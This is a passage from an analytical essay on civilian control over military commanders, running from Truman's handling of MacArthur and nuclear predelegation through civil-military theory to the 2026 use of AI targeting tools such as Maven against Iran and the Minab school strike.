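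Bradley meanwhile did not send MacArthur the order on Chinese air bases. In his memoirs, which his co-author Clay Blair completed after Bradley's death, he explained that he feared MacArthur would carry it out prematurely. This is a late source, but it agrees with his 1951 Senate testimony that Washington needed a commander "more responsive to control from Washington", as quoted in The Freeman (1952), an American magazine. MacArthur's headquarters had also just told the press that he had authority to retaliate against a Soviet attack, which probably did not reassure the Chiefs.

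Withholding the order was not very risky, because the Chiefs had meant to issue it only after an attack. But it meant that MacArthur could not prepare in advance, for example by photographing the airfields. Truman dismissed him within the week, partly because the Chiefs no longer trusted him.

### What Ridgway received

Ridgway did not get the order automatically. On 27 April, sixteen days after taking over, he asked for authority to strike the bases himself, apparently without knowing that Truman had approved something similar three weeks earlier. He argued that the effect of any counterattack would depend entirely on its speed. The Joint Chiefs cleared their answer with Acheson and Truman and granted him the authority the next day. They told him to ask their advice first "if at all possible", to inform them at once in any case, and to avoid publicity until Washington had notified the allies.

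Ridgway's terms were considerably looser than the ones the Chiefs had drafted for MacArthur in April. Under that draft, the Chiefs would have decided whether a major attack had occurred, whereas Ridgway could decide that himself if he could not reach them.

They were less generous about other emergencies, as the account in Schnabel and Watson shows.

| Event | What Ridgway could do | What he still needed |
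|---|---|---|
| Major air attack on UN forces from outside Korea | Strike air bases in Manchuria and China | The Joint Chiefs' advice first, if possible |
| Chinese attack on US forces outside Korea | Defend them immediately | The Joint Chiefs' approval to retaliate against China |
| Soviet attack on his command | Plan a withdrawal from Korea | The Joint Chiefs' approval to begin a major withdrawal |

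Dingman writes that Ridgway's authority to retaliate covered atomic strikes, but this is doubtful. Schnabel and Watson, whom he cites, describe air attacks and reconnaissance without mentioning atomic weapons, and Truman had promised Dean that he would consult his special committee before any atomic use. Cumings reports that Ridgway asked for 38 atomic bombs in May 1951 and did not get them. Strategic Air Command did send a team to Tokyo to plan possible atomic strikes, but that does not show that Ridgway had permission to launch them.

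A later message leaves a little room for doubt. In September 1952 the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered lifting nearly all restrictions on the war except those on attacking the Soviet Union and on using atomic or chemical weapons "other than as now authorized". The phrase might refer to some earlier permission or simply reflect a drafter's caution.

On 19 April Ridgway sent General James Van Fleet, the new commander of the Eighth Army, a message with the subject "Prevention of World War III", in which he reserved for himself the decision to retaliate in any way that might widen the war. He told his air and naval commanders that they could defend their forces aggressively if attacked but could not strike Chinese or Soviet targets without his order. The great air attack never came, so nobody found out how the arrangement would have worked.

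### Eisenhower's advance instructions

Custody of atomic weapons continued to shift to the armed forces. According to Restricted Data, Truman had agreed by September 1952 that the Defense Department would hold all bombs kept overseas and any that it needed at home, while he retained the decision on use. A 1956 agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department went further by letting certain commanders, including the one in the Far East, take custody of weapons by declaring a "defense emergency." The agreement, which covered only possession of the weapons, required that the President be told immediately that the transfer had begun.

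President Dwight Eisenhower dealt separately with permission to use the weapons. In 1956 he authorised the use of nuclear weapons for air defence. He signed a broader authorisation in May 1957, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. This arrangement, usually called predelegation, allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in response to some kinds of attack if there was no time for the President or his successor to decide. Eisenhower was concerned that a surprise attack might kill the President or cut his communications. If nobody else could order a reply, an enemy might gain a great deal by striking Washington first.

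The authority was much graver than Ridgway's, but it too let a named officer act after an attack if there was too little time to consult. Eisenhower worried that someone lower in the chain of command might do something foolish with it. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate facing a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the President. Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in force.

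The political scientist Peter Feaver argued in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) that leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to go off without such an order. Measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. If only the President can release a weapon, an attack on Washington may prevent retaliation. If many officers can release it, retaliation is more certain, but one of them is more likely to act through error or bad judgement. Feaver calls the first approach assertive control and the second delegative control. He argues that the choice between them depends partly on how quickly leaders expect to need the weapons and partly on relations between civilians and officers. Both mattered in April 1951, when the fear of a sudden air attack favoured delegation and Bradley's distrust of MacArthur counted against it.

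Coded locks, known as permissive action links, were meant to ease this tension. By the end of the 1950s many new weapons came with their cores sealed inside, so leaders could no longer keep them harmless by storing the cores elsewhere. In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a single American sentry. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. Troops could not arm a locked weapon without the right code. They could therefore keep it close to the front and ready for use, while someone farther up the chain of command kept the code.

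### How each method can fail

Truman and his successors relied on withholding weapons, stating conditions for their use, and choosing commanders they trusted. Each method had its own weakness.

Withholding a weapon can make it useless in an emergency, which was the Joint Chiefs' objection in the 1940s. Withholding also tends not to last, because every crisis gives leaders a reason to move the weapons closer to the people who might use them. A coded lock helps only if unauthorized people don't have the code. A commander with advance permission to fire also needs the code, so leaders who grant that permission must release the code in advance or risk making the permission useless. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years, though the Air Force has disputed this. American missile submarines went through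 the Cold War without such locks, because the Navy feared that a submarine might lose contact with the shore when it needed a code. Withholding is also impractical for weapons that a commander uses every day. Truman could keep atomic bombs from MacArthur, but MacArthur already had conventional bombers that could have attacked Manchuria, so only orders restrained him from using them there.

Someone has to judge whether a stated condition has been met. The April draft depended on the word "major", and Tedder thought the test should be how much damage an attack did. According to Nitze, he warned that the effects often looked much worse at the time than they turned out to be. A condition can also commit leaders to one explanation of the enemy's conduct before anything has happened. An attack might be a local commander's mistake or a limited reprisal, but according to one document in the UK Cabinet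 papers, a major air attack would have to mean that the enemy had decided to drive the UN out of Korea whatever the consequences. Collins said on 18 April that the United States would have to react even if the British said no, so consulting them might have changed very little.

Commanders also try to widen the conditions. In February 1953 General Mark Clark, Ridgway's successor in the Far East, argued that he needed to hit Manchurian air bases before the enemy could launch an air offensive. In a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, he asked for authority to do so when he judged that enemy air operations threatened his forces. This would have turned retaliation into a first strike based on a forecast. The Joint Chiefs agreed with his view of the threat but wanted to know the facts of the immediate situation before authorising an attack.

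Choosing a trusted commander is the least formal method and perhaps the easiest to misjudge. Ridgway had impressed Washington with his caution, yet it seems that he suggested moving atomic weapons forward in January 1951 and MacArthur refused. On 30 April, two days after receiving his authority to retaliate, Ridgway sent the Chiefs a draft directive that would have let him send troops across the Manchurian and Soviet borders if he thought it necessary. The Chiefs kept the ban. Relying on his reputation alone would have given him a power they had never given MacArthur.

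Trust may also have made it easier for Ridgway to get a restriction lifted. In February 1951 the Chiefs refused MacArthur's request to bomb Rashin, a port near the Soviet border. In August they supported the same request from Ridgway, and Truman approved it, according to documents published by the Office of the Historian. This does not prove that the Chiefs' decision depended more on the commander than on the target, because armistice talks had begun in July and the Chiefs asked Ridgway for his plans before they agreed.

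Written authority also usually stays with a post, even if the President's trust was in the person who held it. Eisenhower gave his instructions to the holders of particular commands, so a new commander could inherit the power to use nuclear weapons from a predecessor whom the President had known much better.

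## What does a civilian veto need in order to work?

A veto works only if leaders learn what a commander intends, decide, and get an order to him before he acts. They also need clear orders, sources of information besides the commander, and the willingness to take the blame for overruling him. In the autumn of 1950, Truman's government lacked these more than it lacked time.

Scholars have written more about the other things a civilian veto needs than about time. Samuel Huntington, Eliot Cohen and Peter Feaver asked how civilians should manage military officers, and Richard Neustadt asked how much a president can achieve by giving orders.

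### Huntington's separate spheres

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Huntington argued that civilians control an army best by making its officers more professional. Politicians decide whether to fight, whom to fight and for what. In the International Churchill Society's summary, officers stay out of politics and in return get as free a hand as possible in military matters. Huntington called this objective control and preferred it to subjective control, in which a civilian group keeps the army loyal by making it share the group's politics. He thought officers devoted to their profession would serve any legitimate government.

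MacArthur broke this bargain in 1951 when he publicly threatened China and wrote to an opposition leader about war policy. But Truman had already confused civilian and military roles at Wake Island by asking a general whether China would enter the war. Pearlman (2006) argues in *Truman and MacArthur* that Truman should have relied on the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department for that judgement. This might not have helped much, since neither held a firm view that differed from MacArthur's.

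The main objection to Huntington is that nobody can say in advance where the line between political and military decisions runs. Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn argue in a 2021 article, which the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, that the line is "where civilian leaders say it is at any given time", and that it moves with the political stakes, the threat and changes in technology. An advance to a river is normally a tactical matter, but it becomes political if a neutral army is waiting on the other side. In November 1950 Washington acted much as Huntington recommended. It set the aim and left the method to the field commander, and a long retreat followed.

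A defender of Huntington could reply that the distance between American troops and China was obviously a political matter, so the civilians had failed to do their part. That is fair, but Truman, who was careful about his powers, called the next crossing of the 38th parallel "a tactical matter". Feaver also objects, in a passage quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, that by many of Huntington's own measures American civilians never adopted objective control, yet the United States prevailed in the Cold War.

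### Cohen's questions

Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) studies Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, four wartime leaders who constantly interfered in military business. According to the Claremont Review of Books, they mastered enough detail to ask uncomfortable questions, and they promoted officers who disagreed with them. Churchill's rule was "It is always right to probe." Cohen calls the result an unequal dialogue, because both sides speak bluntly but the civilian has the last word. The Hoover Institution notes that he rejects two simpler arrangements, one in which generals merely carry out a strategy that civilians have set, and another in which civilians largely leave strategy to the generals.

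At Wake Island, MacArthur put the chance of Chinese intervention at "very little", and neither Truman nor anyone else asked what he would do if he was wrong. Rusk tried to suggest that intervention was possible, but could not get anyone to discuss fallback plans. According to Pearlman, Truman sent Rusk a note saying that he wanted to leave before he got himself into trouble.

The officials who dealt with the Yalu bridges raid three weeks later did much better because they questioned its purpose and risks before it began. But once MacArthur protested, they stopped asking questions too soon, and nobody made him explain why his account of the enemy had changed so much in two days.

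The obvious weakness in Cohen's case is that all four of his leaders were on the winning side, so it cannot show how often interference leads to defeat. The National Defense University's note on the book says that Cold War presidents and defense secretaries sometimes directed operations and sometimes did not, "with inconsistent results". Questions are also of limited use if the person asking has no reason to doubt the answer. Washington's estimates of Chinese strength relied on the same prisoners and patrols as MacArthur's, so a president who asked more questions might have kept getting the same wrong number, though he could still have asked for a plan that did not depend on it.

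### Feaver's employers and agents

Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, starts from the old difficulty that a country wants armed forces strong enough to do whatever civilians ask, but obedient enough to do only that. In *Armed Servants*, Feaver (2003) treats civilians as employers, or principals, and officers as their agents. The officers know more than the civilians about the battlefield and about their own intentions, and they may want something different.

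Employers therefore have to decide how closely to watch, and the more effort watching takes, the less of it they are likely to do. Feaver says that an officer is "working" when he does what civilians want and "shirking" when he follows his own preferences instead, however energetic he is.

Obedience, in this model, depends partly on whether the officer expects civilians to catch and punish him. A simplified version of his calculation is

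g > p × q × c

where g is what he gains by going his own way, p is the chance that civilians find out, q is the chance that they punish him once they know, and c is what the punishment would cost him. He has a reason to shirk when g is the larger side.

Anyone could read MacArthur's public statements, so p was practically 1. But Washington had already let two violations pass that winter, so q must have looked very small by 24 March. Closer monitoring would have made no difference. It would not have helped with his order of 24 October either, because the Joint Chiefs discovered that order at once and then tolerated it.

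Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, ask when civilians punish shirking. Their two cases are MacArthur and General Colin Powell, who obstructed President Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They chose cases in which they saw little doubt that insubordination had occurred. That judgment is reasonable for MacArthur's public statements but too strong for his conduct of operations, because Bradley himself found little evidence that MacArthur had failed to carry out a direct order.

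Critics of Feaver say he makes obedience too much a matter of calculation. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, revises his model to include service culture, the habits and values that officers learn in their own branch. MacArthur's conduct over the bridges gives this some support. He obeyed even though he had got away with the October order two weeks earlier and said a halt threatened his army with destruction. He may have expected open defiance to end his career, but it is at least as likely that, after nearly fifty years as a soldier, he found it hard to refuse a direct order.

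Korea raises another difficulty for Feaver's model. An agent can shirk only if his employer wants something else, and in November 1950 Truman's government wanted North Korea conquered. MacArthur was mostly doing what Truman had asked, which Feaver calls "working", so no amount of monitoring would have protected Truman.

### Neustadt on the price of an order

Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House before he wrote *Presidential Power* (1960), thought a president has three resources: his formal powers, his reputation among other politicians and officials, and his standing with the public (Greenstein, 2010, *Standing Neustadt on His Head*). He argued that formal powers rarely suffice, so a president has to persuade people, even inside his own government, and usually gives a flat order only after persuasion has failed.

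Truman first tried something like persuasion with MacArthur. In August 1950, after MacArthur had made an unauthorised show of friendship with Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, Truman sent Harriman to Tokyo to tell MacArthur to leave Chiang alone and to find out what he wanted in return. MacArthur promised to obey as a soldier and described his plan for Inchon, and Truman then pressed the Pentagon to support it. Pearlman reads this as an implicit bargain. If so, the bargain served Truman badly, because success at Inchon made MacArthur much harder to overrule.

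MacArthur's dismissal was one of three cases Neustadt used to show the limits of command. The others were Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 and Eisenhower's use of troops to desegregate a school in Little Rock in 1957. People obeyed the president each time, but he did not get what he ultimately wanted. Truman hoped that removing MacArthur would help keep the war short and limited. To defend the decision, his government had to say openly that it would not try again to conquer North Korea, and Neustadt thought this gave China less reason to settle quickly.

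Neustadt held that people carry out a president's order without further persuasion only under five conditions. The president must clearly have given the order himself, its meaning must be plain, and it must be public. Its recipients must also have the means to carry it out and accept his right to give it. The order halting the bridge raid was plain, and MacArthur had the means to obey. But it was secret, and he did not realise that it came from Truman. He complied, then appealed over the Joint Chiefs' heads to Truman, who was persuaded to reverse the order the same day.

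Later political scientists have objected that Neustadt underrated orders, since presidents have launched military strikes and frozen foreign assets on their own authority. Greenstein adds that Eisenhower often got his way by hiding his political skill, whereas Neustadt advised presidents to display theirs. Neustadt also judged MacArthur's dismissal by too high a standard, since dismissing a general could hardly have ended the war. MacArthur went on to attack Truman's policy before Congress, but no longer as a serving commander. The dismissal also gave the Chiefs a general in Tokyo to whom they were willing to send orders they had withheld from MacArthur.

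### Was there enough time?

None of these accounts includes a clock, but the timing of a veto is easy to set out. Let a be the time from the commander's decision to an act that nobody can undo. Let d be the time from the same decision until leaders learn of it, r the time they spend deliberating, and o the time their order takes to reach him. A veto can work only if

d + r + o < a

The time for review is a − d, and both the deliberation and the order's journey have to fit inside it.

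| | Order of 24 October 1950 | Yalu bridges, November 1950 | Statement of 24 March 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 28 days, until American troops reached the Yalu | One to two days, until take-off | Unknown; ended at publication |
| d | Less than a day | All but the last 3½ hours of a | At least as long as a |
| r | About a day, ending in acquiescence | About 2 hours 10 minutes, including sending the order | None possible beforehand |
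| o | Would have taken hours | Less than 1 hour 20 minutes | No order possible in time |
| Was d + r + o less than a? | Yes, by weeks | Yes, by 1 hour 20 minutes at most | No |
| Result | Leaders had time and let the order stand | The veto worked, and Truman lifted it the same day | Leaders could not stop the statement |

The March statement was the only case in which Washington had too little time to intervene. The 28 days allowed for the October order may be too generous, since American troops could have alarmed China well before they reached the river, but even a week would have been ample. Take-off is a slightly strict deadline for the bridges, because a radio message might have recalled the bombers.

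The size of d depends on people as well as equipment, because news has to reach someone who can say no. When MacArthur visited Taiwan in the summer of 1950, he told the Pentagon he was going, but according to Pearlman the Pentagon told neither the White House nor the State Department. A commander can also lengthen d on purpose, as MacArthur did with the Inchon plans, and a subordinate can shorten it, as General Stratemeyer did with his separate message about the bridges.

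The value of o depends on more than the speed of a cable. Truman's order dismissing MacArthur never reached Army Secretary Pace, who was supposed to deliver it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that Pace was away at the front and that a power failure slowed the message.

Leaders can avoid the race by forbidding an action in advance, so that d, r and o no longer matter on the day. Truman's order of 6 December 1950 on public statements was meant to do this. It failed in March because Washington had not enforced it in February. The Joint Chiefs could also have told MacArthur on 20 March to say nothing until Truman had made his peace offer, but instead they asked him what freedom of action he needed.

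The inequality matters only when a commander may go ahead unless he hears otherwise. If he has to wait for approval, he may miss an opportunity when leaders are slow, but they keep their veto. On 24 October the Joint Chiefs asked for an explanation without suspending the order, so the army kept advancing while the Chiefs waited for an answer.

### Faster tools for both sides

If nothing else changes, software that helps a commander plan and strike sooner leaves civilians less time to veto the strike, and eventually makes a veto impossible. Suppose better planning tools had got the bombers ready two hours earlier, but Stratemeyer's message had arrived at the same time. Washington would have had an hour and a half before take-off instead of three and a half hours, and its decision would have come about forty minutes after the bombers left.

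But the same tools could also reduce d. If the Pentagon had seen MacArthur's bombing order as soon as he issued it, officials would have had roughly a day or more to consider it, even with the two hours lost. Software could also shorten r by finding the relevant directives, checking a plan against them and laying out the alternatives. If a, d, r and o all shrank in the same proportion, a veto that had been possible before would still be possible. Because a veto depends on the ratio of d + r + o to a, the commander's speed alone doesn't show whether leaders have lost control. That also depends on who can see the plans and when they can see them.

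Deliberation is probably the hardest of these times to shorten. Officials spent some of the two hours on 6 November finding facts, which a machine might do in seconds. They spent the rest judging whether the raid was worth the risk and getting several senior people to agree. Consulting Britain would have taken longer. Some of this slowness is intentional. In a 2022 open letter reproduced by the National Defense University, eight former defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs wrote that the system can respond quickly in a crisis but is "designed to be deliberative" so that nobody misuses military force.

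Leaders may also use any time they gain to put off a decision. Feaver and Kohn observe that civilians like to decide as late as possible, to keep the president's options open, while officers want an early decision so that they can prepare. These habits combined badly in November 1950, when Washington waited to learn what China intended while MacArthur prepared his offensive.

### What leaders need besides time

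Clear orders prevent disobedience, and they save time because nobody has to argue about what the rule was. The order of 6 December was less strict than its reputation suggests. Pearlman notes that it told officials to send the White House their public statements "for information", not for approval. Two days later the Pentagon explained that the order was not meant to stop officers from giving speeches, and offered advice "when you are in doubt". The former secretaries and chairmen say that officers strengthen civilian control when they ask for clarification. MacArthur was seldom in doubt and tended to treat an unclear order as permission, and the Chiefs, who could have clarified it, often preferred not to.

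A civilian veto needs independent information because a commander who wants to continue will usually report reasons for continuing, often sincerely. Truman made the bridge raid depend on how much danger the troops were in, and only MacArthur, who wanted to bomb, could tell him quickly. Washington had some reports of its own, but nobody was clearly responsible for comparing them with MacArthur's and telling the President which to believe.

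Leaders must also be willing to accept the political damage a veto can cause. If they stop an operation, they cannot prove that it would have ended badly, so the commander can claim that it would have won the war. The History News Network's *Why Did Truman Fire MacArthur?* argues that the real puzzle is why Truman took so long to fire him, and points to MacArthur's strong public and political support. Truman also had a military reason to delay. He told the National Security Council on 28 November 1950 that he could not let his commander "lose face before the enemy" during a retreat.

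Pearlman also suggests a more personal reason, that Truman was afraid of becoming the kind of politician he blamed for losing wars. Truman had loved military history since boyhood, and in 1934 he wrote in his diary that Hannibal and Robert E. Lee had lost their wars because of "crazy politicians". This is guesswork about motives, but it fits what happened on 5 April 1951, when a press aide brought Truman the report of MacArthur's letter to Joseph Martin. Truman brushed it aside at first, but when the aide insisted that MacArthur ought to be fired, he read the report again and agreed. MacArthur had said almost everything in the letter before, but now he had said it to the Republican leader in the House. Pearlman thinks this let Truman see MacArthur as a rival politician, whom he could dismiss with a clearer conscience than a general trying to win a war.

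## How much faster do AI tools make a commander?

AI tools have made American commanders much faster at preparing individual strikes, and probably faster at planning whole campaigns. Most of the public evidence comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 alongside an Israeli campaign. The Pentagon has published figures from the operation, but none of them measures the time between a commander's decision and an act that nobody can undo, which determines whether a civilian veto can work.

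### The targeting cycle with Maven in it

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 with the narrow purpose of helping analysts search drone video. Analysts were working sixteen-hour days watching for small anomalies, and engineers thought software could alert them when something of interest appeared. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the idea worked but was not enough, because analysts still had to switch between eight unconnected screens and rely on PowerPoint slides (Stanley 2026). The Maven team therefore sent engineers to work beside military staff and built tools around how the staff made decisions. The data company Palantir supplies the present system, which also contained Anthropic's language model Claude when the war with Iran began.

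Software saves the most time in finding possible targets. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar data and intelligence reports, and marks objects that might be worth attacking. It is faster than a team of analysts but not necessarily more accurate. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The data came out in 2024, and the software has very likely improved since. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone, but gave no figures.

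Next, someone has to check that the object is what the record describes, that the enemy still uses it, and that an attack would not kill too many civilians nearby. Many targets are buildings that intelligence agencies listed years earlier, so this often means finding out whether an old entry is still true. Software can bring up the entry in seconds, but it cannot supply a recent photograph if nobody has taken one, or a warning stored in a system it is not connected to.

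Staff then match the target to a weapon, and a commander approves the attack. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Maven helped to choose the weapons as well as the targets. People still approved the attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, promised in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted by Newswav. But approval can be very quick. The New Yorker found that a user needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The click count shows how few steps the software requires, but a careful officer may still take time to think between them.

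The attack itself takes about as long as it did before AI tools. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly the speed of an airliner and needs about an hour to reach a target 500 miles away, however quickly the target was chosen. Analysts then assess what the missile hit. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks this assessment matters more than whether a person or a machine chose the target. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), he says that armed forces that do not check the results cannot know whether their tools are making things better or worse.

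### What the Pentagon's figures measure

The four best-known figures all appear in Stanley's statement. His office runs Maven and wants to extend it to more than three million users, so he had a strong incentive to present it favorably.

| Stanley's figure | What it seems to measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Upwards of 13,000 targets" struck "in just weeks" | Targets that US forces hit with some help from Maven and a related data platform | How many the software proposed, how many were correct, and how many US forces would have hit anyway |
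| Targeting timelines cut "from days into seconds" | Some part of preparing a target | Where the clock starts and stops, and how long people spent checking |
| Synchronising targeting in Central Command's region cut "from weeks to hours" | Coordinating attacks across the whole theatre | How many hours, and whether legal and political review is included |
| "Over 50 thousand users" | People with access to the platform, in all commands | How many of them choose, check or approve targets |

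The number of targets is the most reliable of these figures because other accounts roughly agree with it. Klare gives a White House count of 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. O'Connor reports more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. An opinion piece by Hudson counts 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them, though "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to showing it on a map. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this is so close to the number of targets struck that somebody may have confused the two.

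The claim of "days into seconds" is much harder to accept as it stands. Stanley applied it to "targeting timelines", which sounds like the whole targeting cycle, and a cycle that ends with a Tomahawk strike cannot take seconds. Cooper had been more careful two months earlier, when he said that AI tools could turn "processes" that used to take hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. Such a process might be searching a week of drone video or compiling a file on a building.

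Suppose, as a made-up example, that a strike used to take 48 hours, with 40 spent on searching and paperwork and eight on checking, approval and the weapon's flight. If software cuts the 40 hours to ten seconds, the strike still takes about eight hours. The searching and paperwork are more than 14,000 times faster, but the commander is only about six times faster. He can get below eight hours only if people spend less time checking and approving, or if he uses a weapon that is already close to the target.

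The claim about synchronisation has received less attention, but it probably matters more to civilian leaders. To synchronise targeting, staffs in different places must agree which ships and aircraft will attack what, and in which order. During the weeks this takes, news of the plan can reach Washington, and somebody may object. If the work takes only hours, anyone who might object has far fewer chances to hear of the plan.

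The number of users is a poor measure of speed. Stanley also mentions hundreds of people using the system at the same time, which better indicates how many were working together. He reports that the number of users has quadrupled, but not whether the additional users include more people to check targets.

### Reviewing 13,000 targets

If one person spent ten minutes on each of 13,000 targets, the review would take about 2,170 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. Spread over the 38 days, it would take seven or eight people working eight hours every day. A large headquarters could manage this even on the first and busiest day, when 1,000 targets would have needed about 167 hours of review, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

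Central Command had lost most of the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. Talking Points Memo reports that the Pentagon cut its team there from ten people to one and refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the war. Ten people working eight-hour days could have spent about 14 minutes on each target, while one person could have spent less than a minute and a half. The comparison is crude, because the team's job was not to review every target and other officers also carried out checks. Still, it suggests that the shortage of review time resulted partly from a choice about staffing.

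The number of targets also makes a small error rate serious. If 99 per cent of the targets were correct, 130 were wrong. In ten minutes, a reviewer could notice a playground in a recent photograph, but could not order new photographs or find out who now works in a building.

No president could review the strikes one by one. Spending an hour a day on them throughout the 38 days would give him about ten seconds for each. Truman did not review every bombing raid in Korea either. He could pick out the one on the Yalu bridges only because General Stratemeyer had sent a separate message.

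### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found that two missiles had hit the school a short time apart. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that after the first missile hit the lower floor, many children died upstairs, where they had gone, when the second one hit. The investigators counted seven points of detonation across the school and the adjacent naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

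The death toll is still uncertain. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. Earlier reports ranged from 165 to 175, and Iranian state media claimed 182.

The building had once been part of the naval compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an American intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019. The note never reached the planners' targeting database because the two systems did not exchange information. The Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as a military site, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* describes how that label passed to Central Command.

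President Donald Trump told reporters on 7 March, without offering evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk landing beside the school. ProPublica notes that only the United States was known to have Tomahawks in this war. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. A formal investigation followed. Michigan Public (2026) expected it to take months and to include interviews with everyone from the planners to the crews who fired.

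As of 26 November, O'Connor writes, the Pentagon had still not published the findings on the school strike. Investigators gave them to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. But another official told the Associated Press, in a July reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Members of Congress demanded publication that month, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect nothing before the 3 November elections.

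The UN mission's September report therefore contains the latest published findings from any official body. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school clearly identifiable.

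The mission also concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact". This fits the account of an outdated label better than that of a stray weapon, but it does not show that the Americans knew the building was a school. An outdated label is a weak legal defence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on old data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

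### What part did AI play at Minab?

Nobody outside the investigation knows whether AI contributed to the strike on the Iranian school, and the reports conflict. Officials told The New York Times in March that AI was an unlikely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed human analysts, but Just Security writes that investigators were considering whether an AI-assisted targeting system had contributed. By November, O'Connor was citing several media reports that blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

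Maven may have presented a wrong database entry as a current target. This is more likely than software misidentifying the school as a naval building from an image, which no published evidence suggests. Planners may also have chosen the building years before, with Maven only helping to schedule the attack.

American forces have made similar mistakes with much less help from AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The technology scholar Kevin Baker gives AI-assisted targeting a larger share of the blame for Minab. In a passage quoted by Small Wars Journal, he wrote that people had failed to update a database and that others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

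Baker is right that speed removes chances to catch an error, but it can explain only part of what went wrong at Minab. The school was a fixed site that the analyst had flagged nearly seven years before the attack, and planners had been preparing targets in Iran for years. The volume of potential targets is a stronger explanation. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that planners had added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, greatly increasing the amount of material to review. An outdated entry could easily survive in such a list.

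Software could also have helped to prevent the strike. Machines are good at tedious work such as comparing old labels with recent satellite images, and a program that searched for analysts' forgotten notes might have found the 2019 note. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they do not get them.

### One target, a class of targets, a new country

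A fast targeting cycle helps a commander strike a target quickly, but it does not necessarily let him widen a war as quickly, because widening a war takes a different kind of decision.

| Decision | Example from Korea | What AI seems to have shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Striking one target | Bombing the bridge at Sinuiju | Most of the preparation |
| Adding a class of targets | Allowing attacks within five miles of the Manchurian border | Drawing up the list, but not deciding whether to allow it |
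| Extending the war to a new country | Bombing air bases in Manchuria | Possibly the planning; there is no evidence about the decision |

All four of the Pentagon's figures concern preparing and coordinating strikes in a war that Trump had already ordered. AI does save time on a single target, even if "seconds" exaggerates how much. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time people have to review the intelligence on each target has become "exceedingly small". Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval might no longer guarantee control.

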